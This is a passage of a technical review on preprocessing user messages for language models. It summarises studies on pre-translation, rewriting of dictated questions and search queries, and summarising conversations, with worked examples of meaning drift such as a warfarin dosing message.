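Translation can help small models even with well-documented languages. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), translating claims into English raised a Llama model's fact-checking accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5% for Romanian and from 24.7% to 64.2% for Greek. A Qwen model gained only 8.4 points in Romanian and 4.2 in Greek. Even with translation, Llama's accuracy on the Romanian claims stayed far below its 80% on English ones, a gap the paper attributes partly to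 oversimplification and lost context.

Translating messages into English also helps with some classification tasks. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was better at judging whether messages were toxic from English translations than from the originals in six of seven low-resource languages. But translation can hurt a model that already knows the language. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), English translations helped most of the models but lowered the performance of Command R+, which its developers had trained on more languages.

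Mitra and Agrawal's results show that the gain from translation is hard to predict for a particular model. On reading questions in Urdu and Yoruba, translating everything raised Qwen3-4B's score from 46.0% to 85.4% but left Llama 3.1 8B's at about 44%. It isn't clear why Llama gained nothing. If both models received the same English text, Llama should have scored much higher on it than on Yoruba, so the difference may come from the test set-up.

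In the same study, giving the models both the original and the translation lowered Llama's accuracy on reading questions in Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili from 68.9% to 61.8%. On harder exam questions in the same languages, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.7% to 46.4%, but the gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy widened from 13.8 to 21.5 points. An application that asks a person to check low-confidence answers would then miss more of the wrong ones.

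### Deciding message by message

A gate is a rule or classifier that selects which messages a step applies to. The simplest gate for translation is a list of languages. Wu and colleagues built a more complex one, which compares the model's answers with and without translation and predicts which is right. It scored 82.3% on the exam questions, against 81.7% for translating everything. A perfect gate would have scored 88.3%, so theirs achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain. It also requires the model to answer every question twice, which is a lot of extra computation for 0.6 points.

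Asking the model whether it needs a translation worked less well than translating everything, scoring 82.8% against 84.0% in another of Wu and colleagues' comparisons. Asking does seem cheaper, but language models tend to be overconfident in languages they handle poorly.

In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to judge better when to use a translator. During training, the model answered each question several times and could call a translator. A fixed penalty for every call taught it to avoid translation even where it needed help, so they applied the penalty only if enough of the answers without translation were correct. This raised the model's score on questions in low-resource languages from 43.7% to 74.5%, compared with 48.7% under the fixed penalty. Overall, the model trained with the conditional penalty matched a version that translated almost everything,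 at 66% of the cost.

The model also learned to leave instruction-following tasks untranslated, even in low-resource languages. This makes sense if a task specifies exact words or a format that translation would change.

Two features of the experiment favour translation, though. The translator had 122 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as the model it translated for. The researchers also built much of their data by translating English questions, and kept only those whose meaning was preserved when they were translated back into English, which isn't guaranteed for real messages.

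### What translation loses

Translating a message can lose cultural meaning and measurably reduce accuracy. *CulturALL* (2026) tests models on everyday tasks that depend on local knowledge. Translating the questions into English lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, to 36.4%. The paper suggests that the original language carries information about the setting that translation weakens. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), however, two models did better with English prompts when predicting how people from different cultures would feel about something, so developers can't assume that the user's language is best for every question about culture.

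Translation can lose the legal meaning of a word that also has an everyday one. A Spanish user who asks "¿ha prescrito la deuda?" wants to know whether a debt is now too old for a court to enforce. A translator that picks the medical sense might produce "has the debt been prescribed?", and a model could easily miss that the question is about a time limit.

Forms of address are hard to translate in both directions. "¿Puede tomar dos?" can mean "can he take two?", "can she take two?" or a polite "can you take two?" If the user mentioned their mother in an earlier message, the translator can only choose correctly if it receives the whole conversation. When the answer is translated back into Spanish, English "you" doesn't indicate whether to use the formal "usted" or the familiar "tú", so the translator has to look at how the user wrote.

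Translators can corrupt names by respelling them or treating them as ordinary words. In the study by Mondshine and colleagues, the best score for finding names in Serbian text was 0.77, and the reported gain implies that full pre-translation scored about 0.21. The test counts a respelled name as wrong even if a reader would recognise it. That is harsh for a chat, but appropriate if the application uses the name to look up a patient's record. Drug names also need protection from errors like the Chinese translation that turned Coumadin into "soybean".

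A typo can become much harder to notice after translation. Consider this invented message from someone caring for a woman called Dolores:

> dolores no tomo la pastilla anoche

A user might type "dolores no tomo la pastilla anoche", leaving out the capital and accent in "Dolores no tomó la pastilla anoche" ("Dolores didn't take the pill last night"). But "dolores" also means "pains", and "tomo" means "I take", so a translator might produce "Pain. I didn't take the pill last night". This adds a symptom and attributes the missed dose to the wrong person. Because the English is fluent, it gives the model no sign of the error. Given the Spanish original, the model might still infer what the user meant. Zhao and colleagues found that typos harm translation into English more than translation out of it, which suggests that this risk isn't limited to invented examples.

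Languages normally written in other alphabets are often typed in Latin letters, which creates further problems. In Hindi, "maine kal warfarin nahi li, kya main kal do le sakta hoon?" means "I didn't take my warfarin yesterday, can I take two tomorrow?" The word "kal" means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and the verb shows which. "Main" ("I") and "do" ("two") are also English words. A gate that identifies languages by their alphabet would classify the message as English and skip translation. An English spelling corrector would then accept "do" and might change "kal" to "call".

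Translating a mixed-language message in pieces is risky. In "kal warfarin miss ho gayi, can I take 2 kal?", the first "kal" means "yesterday" and the second "tomorrow". If the layer extracts the Hindi words and translates them separately, the final "kal" loses its verb and could be translated as "yesterday". It's safer to give the translator the whole message and tell it that the languages may be mixed. If the main model handles such messages well in testing, it's safer still to leave them untranslated.

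A language model used as a translator may fail more visibly, by refusing to translate offensive or alarming text. *Translate, then Detect* tracks how often this happens. If a pharmacy's translator refuses a message about an overdose, the layer should send the original message to the answering model or to a person, never an empty string or an apology.

A good translator may not exist for the least documented languages. *BYOL* (2026) recommends translating both the user's message and the model's answer when a language has too little text to train a model on, but only if the translator is adequate, because its errors carry over into the answer.

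### Learning how to rewrite each question

*Rewrite What Matters* describes mRewriter-R1, a system that rewrites each question in three rounds. In the first, it can keep the original language, translate everything, translate only key terms, or add a translation to the original. In the second, it can reorganise the question, for example by separating the conditions from what the user wants to know. In the third, it can clarify ambiguous wording. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on whether a separate, unchanged model then answered correctly.

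Both the rewriter and the answering model were versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy, as a percentage, was as follows:

| Test | Direct inference | Pre-translation | mRewriter-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 11 languages | 65.2 | 68.7 | 73.9 |
| Cause and effect, 11 languages | 73.6 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| Reading, 10 languages | 75.6 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

The 402 corrected and 110 spoiled answers come from the 2,750 mathematics questions. Direct inference had answered about 1,790 of these correctly, so the step spoiled about 6% of the answers that had been correct. Two other rewriting methods spoiled more than twice as many answers. A net gain of 292 answers would raise accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, but the accuracy table shows a gain of 8.7. The accuracy figures average three runs, which may account for the difference.

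Translation accounted for less than half of the gain in mathematics. With the first round removed, accuracy was still 71.5%. Accuracy on English questions, which need no translation, rose from 87.2% to 92.8%. Limiting the model to a fixed set of changes mattered more. When it could rewrite freely, accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below direct inference.

Part of the gain may also come from shorter answers. Answers averaged 218 tokens after mRewriter-R1, compared with 507 with direct inference and exactly 512 with pre-translation, which looks like a cap on their length. If the cap cut off some of the longer answers before the result, shorter answers would score better even if the rewritten questions were no easier to understand.

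The paper reports that more than 95% of the rewritten questions stayed very close in meaning to the originals, as measured by an automatic similarity score. Such a score can stay high even when a rewrite changes "1 mg" to "4 mg", so protected spans still need a separate check.

When the system processed many questions together, it averaged 0.54 seconds per question, compared with 0.72 for direct inference, because its answers were shorter. But a chat assistant often has to process each message as soon as it arrives. With one question at a time, the median was about 4.2 seconds, and 5% of questions took longer than 8.3 seconds. The paper gives no comparable figure for direct inference, so the extra delay is unknown.

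Using a better model may be a simpler fix than adding a rewriter. Even after rewriting, Qwen2.5-7B solved 24.8% of the Swahili mathematics problems. The current commercial models that Han and colleagues tested solved more than 90% of similar problems in low-resource Southeast Asian languages without rewriting.

### Choosing by language, task and model

The evidence supports sending user messages to a current leading model untranslated by default, with the developer's instruction in English. Exceptions depend on how well the model handles the user's language and on what the task requires.

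| Situation | Start with |
|---|---|
| The model answers nearly as well in the language as in English | Direct inference |
| The model is much weaker in the language, and a good translator exists | Pre-translation of the question and the context together |
| The model is weak in the language, and no good translator exists | A stronger model, or a person who speaks the language |
| The answer must reproduce names, doses or wording from a text | Original text, with only the instruction in English |
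| The question depends on local law or culture | Direct inference, with a translation added only if tests show that it helps |
| The message mixes languages or uses Latin letters for another script | Direct inference on the whole message |

To find out which row applies, the developer can compare the model's scores on the same questions in English and in the user's language. If the gap is two points, even perfect translation could improve scores only slightly. If it's thirty, translation is worth testing, preferably on messages that speakers of the language wrote themselves. The developer should decide separately for each language, because an average over Spanish and Yoruba would represent neither well. Telling users to write in English instead is risky, since second-language English lowered scores more than severe typos did on several tests.

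Direct inference is the best option to try first for the Sintrom message. Current models handle Spanish nearly as well as English, and a translator could change the brand name or the two tablet strengths that the answer depends on.

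## Rewriting a message or search query

Unlike a translator, a rewriter may merge and reorder the user's statements, drop what looks redundant and add what the user probably meant. This freedom helps with a rambling message, but it can also change the user's question.

### How a rewriter works, and how meaning drifts

Most rewriters are general language models with a prompt. The prompt describes the form the message should take, lists what the model may not change, and includes an instruction not to answer the message. For example, in one prompt for dictated questions, Hu and colleagues tell the model to keep the facts in their original order and in separate sentences, leave the question at the end, and remove only fillers, repetitions and similar clutter. The model has to put its rewrite between two tags, and a program then extracts it and sends it to the answering model.

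The rewriter's prompt has to forbid answering the user's message, because the message is itself an instruction and the rewriter sometimes follows it. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, describe a message that began with "modify:" followed by some text. The rewriter modified the text instead of rewording the request. In a preprocessing layer, the answering model would then receive the edited text without a request.

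Meaning drift is a change in what is asked or stated that a preprocessing step introduces. Here are four invented rewrites of the warfarin message, all of which look tidier than the original:

| Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|
| I missed tonight's warfarin. Can I take two 5mg tablets tomorrow? | Drops the 3mg tablets |
| I missed tonight's 5mg dose of warfarin. Can I take two 5mg tablets tomorrow, not the 3mg ones? | Adds a usual dose |
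| I missed tonight's warfarin. Can I take two 5mg tablets tomorrow instead of my usual 3mg? | Turns the tablets to avoid into the usual dose |
| What should I do if I miss a dose of a blood thinner? | Replaces the user's plan with a general question |

A program that compares numbers could catch the first, second and fourth. The third contains the same numbers as the raw message, so only a check of the meaning would catch it.

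Some additions are wrong even though evidence supports them. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of video search in the Chinese app WeChat, distinguishes hallucination from intent drift. Hallucination adds something that neither the query nor the user's history supports. Intent drift adds something the history supports but the user doesn't currently want. In one example, a rewriter steered the query "crepe cake" towards recipes when the user wanted videos of people eating it. Checking a rewrite against the conversation would catch a hallucination but could easily miss intent drift.

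Rewriters also tend to shorten text. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve argumentative texts. The models cut the length, merged sentences and used longer words, and the texts generally became more coherent and persuasive. Merging sentences can attach a condition to the wrong thing, and the smoother result makes the mistake harder to notice.

### What dictation clean-up does to accuracy

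Hu and colleagues tested rewriting on dictated questions with a program called HIVE. They used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and six benchmarks: three sets of school mathematics problems, a set of Python programming tasks and two multiple-choice tests. They scored about 550,000 answers in total.

A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, simulated speech by rewriting each written question as a person might say it, either casually, with fillers and false starts, or as in a prepared talk. Three methods were then used to clean the casual version. A simple program deleted the fillers, a language model tidied the wording while keeping the order, and a language model compressed the question into the short form a textbook would use. The tidying step ran twice, once with Qwen and once with Llama 3.1 8B.

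Their main figures are relative changes (performance drop rates with a minus sign), based on a geometric mean over the six benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the average change in percentage points. The middle column includes only questions whose meaning a language model judged to be unchanged.

| Version of the question | Relative change | Relative change, same question only | Change in points |
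|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, mean of six kinds | −3.0% | −2.7% | −1.8 |
| Prepared speech | −4.1% | −3.7% | −2.5 |
| Casual speech | −7.4% | −7.0% | −4.6 |
| Casual speech, fillers deleted | −7.6% | −6.7% | −4.8 |
| Casual speech, tidied by Qwen | −7.0% | −5.5% | −4.5 |
| Casual speech, tidied by Llama | −8.1% | −6.4% | −5.1 |
| Casual speech, compressed | −24.1% | −14.9% | −15.3 |

The table compares every row with the original written question, which a real layer never has. A real layer receives the casual transcript and either cleans it or leaves it alone, so the useful comparison is between the casual row and the rows below it. Compared with leaving the transcript untouched, deleting fillers did not improve accuracy, tidying made little difference, and compression lowered accuracy by about 18% (0.759 ÷ 0.926 = 0.82).

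Compression did damage partly by changing what the questions meant. The rewriter was prompted to preserve the exact meaning, but the judge found that only 73% of the compressed questions kept it, compared with 83% to 85% of the tidied ones and 89% of the casual transcripts. Compression still did clear harm among the questions that the judge passed.

However, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was not very reliable, and it had also written most of the rewrites. Hu and colleagues read 20 questions that it had passed but that a model then got wrong, and found that 3 had changed meaning. It is also hard to explain why moving the question in front of the facts, which changed none of them, lowered accuracy by 3.0% overall but by 23.3% on the questions that the judge passed. The judge may have passed only a small and unusual group of these reordered questions, so the −14.9% for compression is also a rough figure.

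According to the main text, tidying recovers almost nothing, but the appendix states that order-preserving tidying recovers 25% to 50% of the loss from casual speech, except on GSM8K, the best-known of the mathematics sets, where it recovers essentially none. The results by benchmark support partial recovery mainly on the two multiple-choice tests, where tidying by Qwen reduced the loss from 4.1 to 2.5 points in one and from 1.6 to 1.2 in the other. The loss grew from 5.7 to 6.6 points on GSM8K, and from 6.2 to 11.0 on the programming tasks when Llama tidied them. The appendix also describes an earlier set of runs on four benchmarks, which may be the source of the higher estimate.

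On mathematics and programming, models scored 6 to 7 points lower on the dictated versions and their rewrites than on the questions with typing errors. On multiple-choice tests there was no clear difference, perhaps because the answer options again helped the models work out the question.

### Lost tokens and misplaced facts

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the loss of the question's original tokens. The share of original tokens that survived tracked accuracy far more closely than the share of new tokens did. For example, if a 40-token question is rewritten as 50 tokens, 30 of them from the original, the survival rate is 75% (30 of 40) and the share of new tokens is 40% (20 of 50).

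Some rewrites in the experiment lowered accuracy even though they kept most of the tokens. Inserting fillers into a written question kept 94.7% of its tokens but still lowered accuracy, and moving the question to the front kept 95.7% and lowered it by 1.8 points. The correlation also doesn't show whether lost tokens or lost meaning caused the drop, because a rewrite that replaces half of the words has more chances to change a fact. Token survival is still a useful warning sign for a preprocessing layer, and someone should read the output of any tidying step that replaces half of a message's tokens.

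A model can get the casual version of a problem wrong even when every fact is still there. For example, the written version of a problem about two DVDs contains the sentence "A DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks." One DVD has already been played 356 times and the other 135. Llama 3.1 8B applied the limit to each disc and correctly found that (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 plays were left. In the casual version, the same fact was part of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied the limit to the two discs combined, calculating 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

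In 11 of the 20 failures that Hu and colleagues read, the model had attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. In 5 others, it worked out the intermediate quantities but answered the wrong final question. None of the failures was an arithmetic mistake. The run-on sentences seem to be the problem, rather than missing punctuation alone, since removing capitals and punctuation from well-written questions did little harm.

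This suggests why tidying failed on mathematics even though its prompt asked for separate sentences in the original order. Splitting a run-on sentence requires working out what each fact refers to, and a small rewriter can get this wrong just as a small answering model does. If it misreads 1,000 plays as the total for both DVDs, the answering model will receive that as a clear premise, with no sign of the error.

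Hu and colleagues also considered whether the models had memorised the test questions and so did worse on any rewording. The average loss from speech and its rewrites was 9.0 points on GSM8K, 8.8 on a version with new names and numbers, and 7.1 on newly written problems, so memorisation can explain only a small part of the loss. Training a model to tolerate speech didn't work either. The setting that raised Llama's accuracy on casual speech from 57.2% to 58.3% lowered its accuracy on written questions from 60.9% to 58.0%.

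The 7.5% of answers that changed between identical runs also affect any count of the answers a rewriter repairs and spoils. The researchers had set the models to always choose the most likely token, and they attribute the changes to how the software processes questions in batches. If such changes split evenly between repairing and spoiling answers, a step that did nothing would appear to repair about 37 answers in every 1,000 and spoil about as many.

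### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3-8B can answer directly or reason first. On 164 GSM8K problems, reasoning raised its accuracy on the written questions from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table gives the drop in accuracy from each alteration, in percentage points, compared with the written questions in the same mode.

| Alteration | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letters | 7.3 | about 0 |
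| Neighbouring keys | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Added fillers | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compression | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Reasoning gives a model time to restore a misspelled word from its letters and context, but the model can't restore a condition that compression has removed. Each problem counts for 0.6 points here, so the small improvement on casual speech is one or two problems.

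A stronger model gave the opposite result for typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard noise lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. Developers therefore can't assume that a reasoning model makes spelling correction unnecessary, and should test with the reasoning setting they plan to use.

### Small rewriters, simulated speech and real transcripts

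Each question in HIVE was a single message, so the rewriters had no conversation to draw on. The rewriters had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a commercial dictation tool may use a much better model. A language model wrote the "speech", so it contained fillers and rambling but none of the transcription errors that a real speech recogniser makes.

Research on real transcripts also finds considerable damage, at least when the corrector works from text alone. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) gave language models with no special training one transcript from a speech recogniser and asked them to correct it. They introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that were already correct. Word error rate, the usual measure, counts wrong words over the whole collection, so repairs elsewhere can hide this damage. Giving the models the audio reduced the damage from those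 that changed too much and increased the repairs by those that changed too little.

Some correctors receive several candidate transcripts from the recogniser, and researchers report gains for systems trained on such lists. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), on speech affected by motor disorders, gives a language model several candidates and has it rewrite only the passages where the recogniser's confidence was low. This is the same idea as a protected span, except that the recogniser's confidence determines what is protected. An application that receives only finished text from a dictation tool can't do this.

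Even with access to the audio, a model can still get the transcript wrong. *Mind the Pause* (2026), which argues for training models specifically to remove hesitations, gives the example of a Bengali speaker who hesitantly wondered whether to start something again. Qwen2-Audio-7B, which processes speech directly, transcribed this as "I will go home".

### When rewriting improves answers

HIVE started with carefully edited exam questions, which leave a rewriter little to improve. Sarkar and colleagues used real messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They looked for replies where the user seemed dissatisfied, then took that user's previous message. A language model rewrote the message using the conversation so far, a model answered the new version, and GPT-4o judged whether the new answer was better than the original.

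| Rewriter | Answering model | New answer better | New answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 36.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Ministral 3B | Ministral 3B | 42.6% | 56.7% |
| Ministral 3B | GPT-4o | 66.8% | 31.8% |

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that even small models can be effective rewriters if a strong model answers. The results don't establish this, because the logged answers used for comparison came from earlier ChatGPT models, and GPT-4o was not tested on the raw messages. GPT-4o might have beaten many of the logged answers without any rewriting. With Ministral as the rewriter, changing only the answering model raised the share of better answers by 24 percentage points.

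The judging may also have favoured the rewrites. GPT-4o compared the original message and its answer with the rewritten message and its answer, so a rewrite could win with a good answer to a slightly different question. In one sample, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme scores in 82% of cases and never declared a tie, while human raters gave extreme scores in 12% and ties in 23%.

The check of whether rewrites preserved the user's intent is more convincing because people did it. Of 100 rewrites, 74 clearly kept the intent, 21 kept it somewhat, and 5 kept it less than that. The faithful rewrites mostly just improved the structure or removed excess words. Many of those that changed the intent came from writing requests with explicit content, which the rewriter had made more respectable. For software questions, the less faithful rewrites mostly added detail or spelled out a goal.

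Rewriting worked better later in a conversation. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of better answers rose from 68% in conversations of fewer than five turns to 81% in longer ones, probably because the rewriter had more evidence about what the user wanted. The prompt also made the rewriter list its assumptions. People found assumptions in 74 of the 100 rewrites and considered them very plausible in 65% of those cases, but plausible assumptions did not clearly lead to better answers. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation, the assistant should ask a question instead of guessing.

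Studies with fixed correct answers avoid relying on a biased judge, and some report large gains. In *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), eight models solved an average of 56.0% of problems in their original wording and 69.6% with the best kind of rewrite for each model. This gain is larger than a new user would get, because the figures come from the training set and the best kind of rewrite was chosen after the scores were known. Rewriting every problem also caused models to fail many problems they had solved in the original wording. A perfect gate that chose the best version of each problem, including the original, would raise accuracy to 83.6%.

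Weaker models generally gain more from rewording. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) found that rewording grammatically complicated mathematics questions into familiar forms raised accuracy, most of all for the weaker models tested. But in *The Wording Effect* (2026), which compared many phrasings of the same problems on eight models, rephrasing lost more correct answers than it gained. A plausible explanation is that a wording chosen to suit a particular model can help it, while an arbitrary change to an already clear question is more likely to hurt.

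Having a stronger model reword questions can help a small model answer them. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) tests models on questions about audio recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered 43.4% correctly in the original wording, 48.2% after a much larger Qwen model reworded them, and 48.6% after GPT-4o did. The paper attributes the gains to clues in the new wording that let the model guess without relying on the sound. If a rewriter helps by adding some of its own knowledge to the question, it may be simpler to have the rewriter answer instead.

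Training can help a small model produce good rewrites. The earlier *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) got unsatisfactory results from small rewriters on language-understanding tasks and used the main model instead, with a similarity check to filter out bad rewrites. In *TAPR*, Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) trained a small Phi-4 model by reinforcement learning, basing the reward on a judge's ratings of both the rewritten prompt and the answer it produced. They report higher accuracy on factual questions and school mathematics. Including the answer in the reward is sensible, because a rewrite that looks better doesn't necessarily produce a better answer.

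### Rewriting a search query

For document search, a good query resembles the documents. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Varun Kotte of Adobe tested dense retrieval, which uses a model to convert the query and each document into lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's. A small language model, Ministral 8B, rewrote each query once, following a prompt to keep the intent, improve clarity and add relevant context.

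Kotte measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results:

DCG = sum over positions *i* from 1 to 10 of relevance(*i*) ÷ log₂(*i* + 1)

nDCG = DCG ÷ the DCG of the best possible order

If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it is ranked first, 0.5 when it is third (because log₂ 4 = 2), and 0 when it isn't in the top ten. The table gives scores for one search model and the average relative change over four versions of two search models.

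| Collection | Queries | Original query | Rewritten query | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (personal finance) | 648 | 0.500 | 0.448 | −9.0% |
| TREC-COVID (pandemic research) | 50 | 0.513 | 0.559 | +5.1% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 300 | 0.656 | 0.655 | +0.3% |

The loss on FiQA is well established. All four versions did worse, and so did two other set-ups, one with GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter and one with less random output from Ministral. The gain on TREC-COVID is less certain, because it is based on 50 queries and isn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The change on SciFact was indistinguishable from zero.

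One FiQA user asked "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" (a Roth IRA is a US retirement account). The rewriter changed "transfer" to "rollover", but the relevant document used only "transfer". That document dropped from first place to outside the top ten, so the score fell from 1 to 0. The change also altered the meaning, since "rollover" usually refers to money coming from another retirement plan. In another query, the rewriter replaced "doing your homework" on stocks with "conducting independent research". The better document contained the informal phrase, and the score again fell from 1 to 0.

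Similar substitutions helped on TREC-COVID. One query, about which biomarkers predict a severe course of infection, used "2019-nCOV", an early name for the virus, but most of the documents used "COVID-19". When the rewriter replaced the early name with "COVID-19", the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87.

About 95% of rewrites replaced at least one word, whether the results improved, worsened or stayed the same. Kotte therefore argues that rewriting helps when it moves a query towards the collection's vocabulary. On FiQA, the share of query words that also appeared in relevant documents fell from 56.4% to 55.0% after rewriting.

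A second measure divides each new word's frequency in the collection by that of the word it replaced. On TREC-COVID, the average was 1,153 for queries that improved and 2.7 for those that got worse. A few changes, such as "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19", account for most of this gap. The medians were much closer, at 2.54 and 1.99, and the share of queries that moved towards more common words was larger among those that got worse than among those that improved. The examples make the explanation plausible, but these measures don't predict the outcome for an individual query very well.

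### Choosing which queries to rewrite

Kotte also built a gate to predict which rewrites would do harm. It used the change in vocabulary overlap with the relevant documents, the share of new words in the rewrite, and the change in length. A real search system couldn't compute the first of these because it doesn't know the relevant documents in advance, so the test gave the gate an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

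Even so, the gate was weak. Given one harmful and one harmless rewrite, it would rank the harmful one as riskier 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the chosen threshold, it caught 87% of the harmful rewrites on FiQA, but 61% of its warnings were false alarms. These are the average scores over the three collections:

| Policy | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 0.556 |
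| Always rewrite | 0.554 |
| Gate | 0.563 |
| Rewrite only on TREC-COVID | 0.572 |
| Perfect choice for every query | 0.604 |

The gate avoided most of the loss on FiQA, but its advantage over never rewriting could be due to chance. A simple rule for each collection did better, partly because Kotte already knew that rewriting had helped on TREC-COVID. A developer can get the same information by testing on past queries. A prompt that told the rewriter to keep all technical terms, names and numbers reduced the share of harmful rewrites on FiQA from 35% to 24%. Training the search models briefly on financial questions improved their FiQA scores by 1.4% and 4.3% without any rewriting.

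Gating worked better when the system kept the original results and added new ones. In *Better Together*, Shanian, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched about 512,000 synthetic company documents with 470 questions. The top ten results included at least one relevant document 39.2% of the time with the original question, and 42.9% with the best single method of changing it. Merging the results of the original question and three other methods raised this to 51.7%. Searching more deeply with the original question alone gave about 44.3%, so most of the gain came from the different wordings.

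Their gate used the search system's own score for its top result. If the score was low, the system ran a second search with a model-written passage added to the question, then merged the two sets of results. This extra search ran for 39% of the company questions and raised success to 43.6%. Running it for every question raised success to 47.9%, so the gate achieved half of the gain with 61% fewer calls to the rewriter. The gate made the results worse for only one of 1,410 test searches. In a smaller test with 200 questions, it also improved the answers a model wrote from the documents.

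Unlike Kotte's gate, this one uses information that a live system has, and a bad rewrite usually can't push out a good original result. The studies also measured different things. When Shanian and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, the search returned a relevant document in the top ten for more of the company questions, but nDCG fell slightly, from 32.0 to 31.0. A rewrite can bring in a larger number of relevant documents but rank them lower. The lower ranking matters less if the answering model reads all ten.

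Merging didn't help on AmbigNQ, a collection of ambiguous questions. The different wordings returned almost the same documents, and merging four methods did 2.4 points worse than the best single one. The gate rarely started an extra search there, which avoided most of the problem. Shanian and colleagues ran the gate only as a simulation on stored results, so its benefit to real users is still unknown. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) also supports deciding case by case. Rewriting by GPT-4o generally improved search, but letting a model decide when to rewrite worked best.

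Ren and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model for WeChat's video search that can either rewrite a query or leave it unchanged. In the last stage of training, the model earned a reward only if it produced exactly what the user had typed next or correctly left the query alone. The final model recognised 53% of the queries it should have left alone, compared with 23% for a version trained without this stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro added unsupported details in 0.8% of the cases that needed a rewrite, compared with 2.4% for the final model, but it missed more of the rewrites that users needed.

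In a ten-day live test against WeChat's previous rewriter, the new rewriter changed 42% of queries. Users clicked on 3.0% more results and rephrased their searches 2.4% less often. The test doesn't show how either rewriter would compare with no rewriting.

The system searches with both the original and the rewritten query and uses both to rank the videos, but a bad rewrite can still make the results worse. One user had earlier looked for the account of a particular city's education bureau and then searched for "education account". The rewriter produced "Education Bureau video account", leaving out the city. The comparison system had put videos from the right account in the first two places, but with the rewrite none appeared in the first six.

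## Summarising long messages and conversations

A summariser changes the input more than a rewriter does, because it is meant to leave things out. It may shorten a single long message or a conversation of many turns. The summary helps if the omitted text was misleading the model, but does harm if the answer depended on that text.

### Why long or wandering input causes errors

Suppose the pharmacy user follows the warfarin message with three more. They first ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Then they tell the assistant to forget the ibuprofen, since they only took one and have now found some paracetamol. Finally, they write that they missed last night's warfarin, not tonight's, and ask what to do.

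To answer, the model has to combine facts from all four messages, use the corrected day and ignore both the sore back and the withdrawn question about ibuprofen. But it should still consider the ibuprofen tablet the user took, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin.

Evidence on whether length alone does much harm is mixed. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a software company, found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Yet in the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, a long, irrelevant introduction hardly affected a model's score on clean mathematics problems. The evidence that scattered facts and changed requests do harm is stronger. A good summary could gather the facts and remove whatever the user has taken back.

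### Four forms of summary

The table shows what each form might produce from the pharmacy conversation.

| Form | Possible output | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted sentences | The first and last messages, copied exactly | Omits the ibuprofen tablet and gives two different days for the missed dose |
| Free summary | "The user missed last night's warfarin and wants to take two tablets tomorrow." | Omits the tablet strengths and the ibuprofen |
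| Running summary | A similar summary, updated after every message | Carries an early mistake into every later version |
| Structured list of current requirements | Missed: last night's warfarin. Plan: two 5mg tablets tomorrow. Excluded: the 3mg tablets. Also taken: one ibuprofen. | Deletes a fact along with a withdrawn question |

Extraction is the easiest to check, because a program can confirm that every sentence appears in the raw message. The sentences can still mislead without the ones around them. "I only took one" could seem to refer to a warfarin tablet if the summary omits the sentence about ibuprofen.

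A running summary is riskier than a single one because each update builds on the previous summary. If each update independently has a 98% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of surviving 20 updates. A layer that stores the raw messages can avoid this accumulated loss by writing each new summary from them.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when users reveal a task gradually. They took 600 complete instructions for six tasks, including programming, database queries, school mathematics and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it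 will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A small language model simulated the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

Across fifteen models, the average score was 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given complete. Listing all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of the original score, so splitting the instruction had removed little information. The models mostly became less consistent. On the same instruction, the gap between a model's good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points, while the score of its good runs fell by only 16%.

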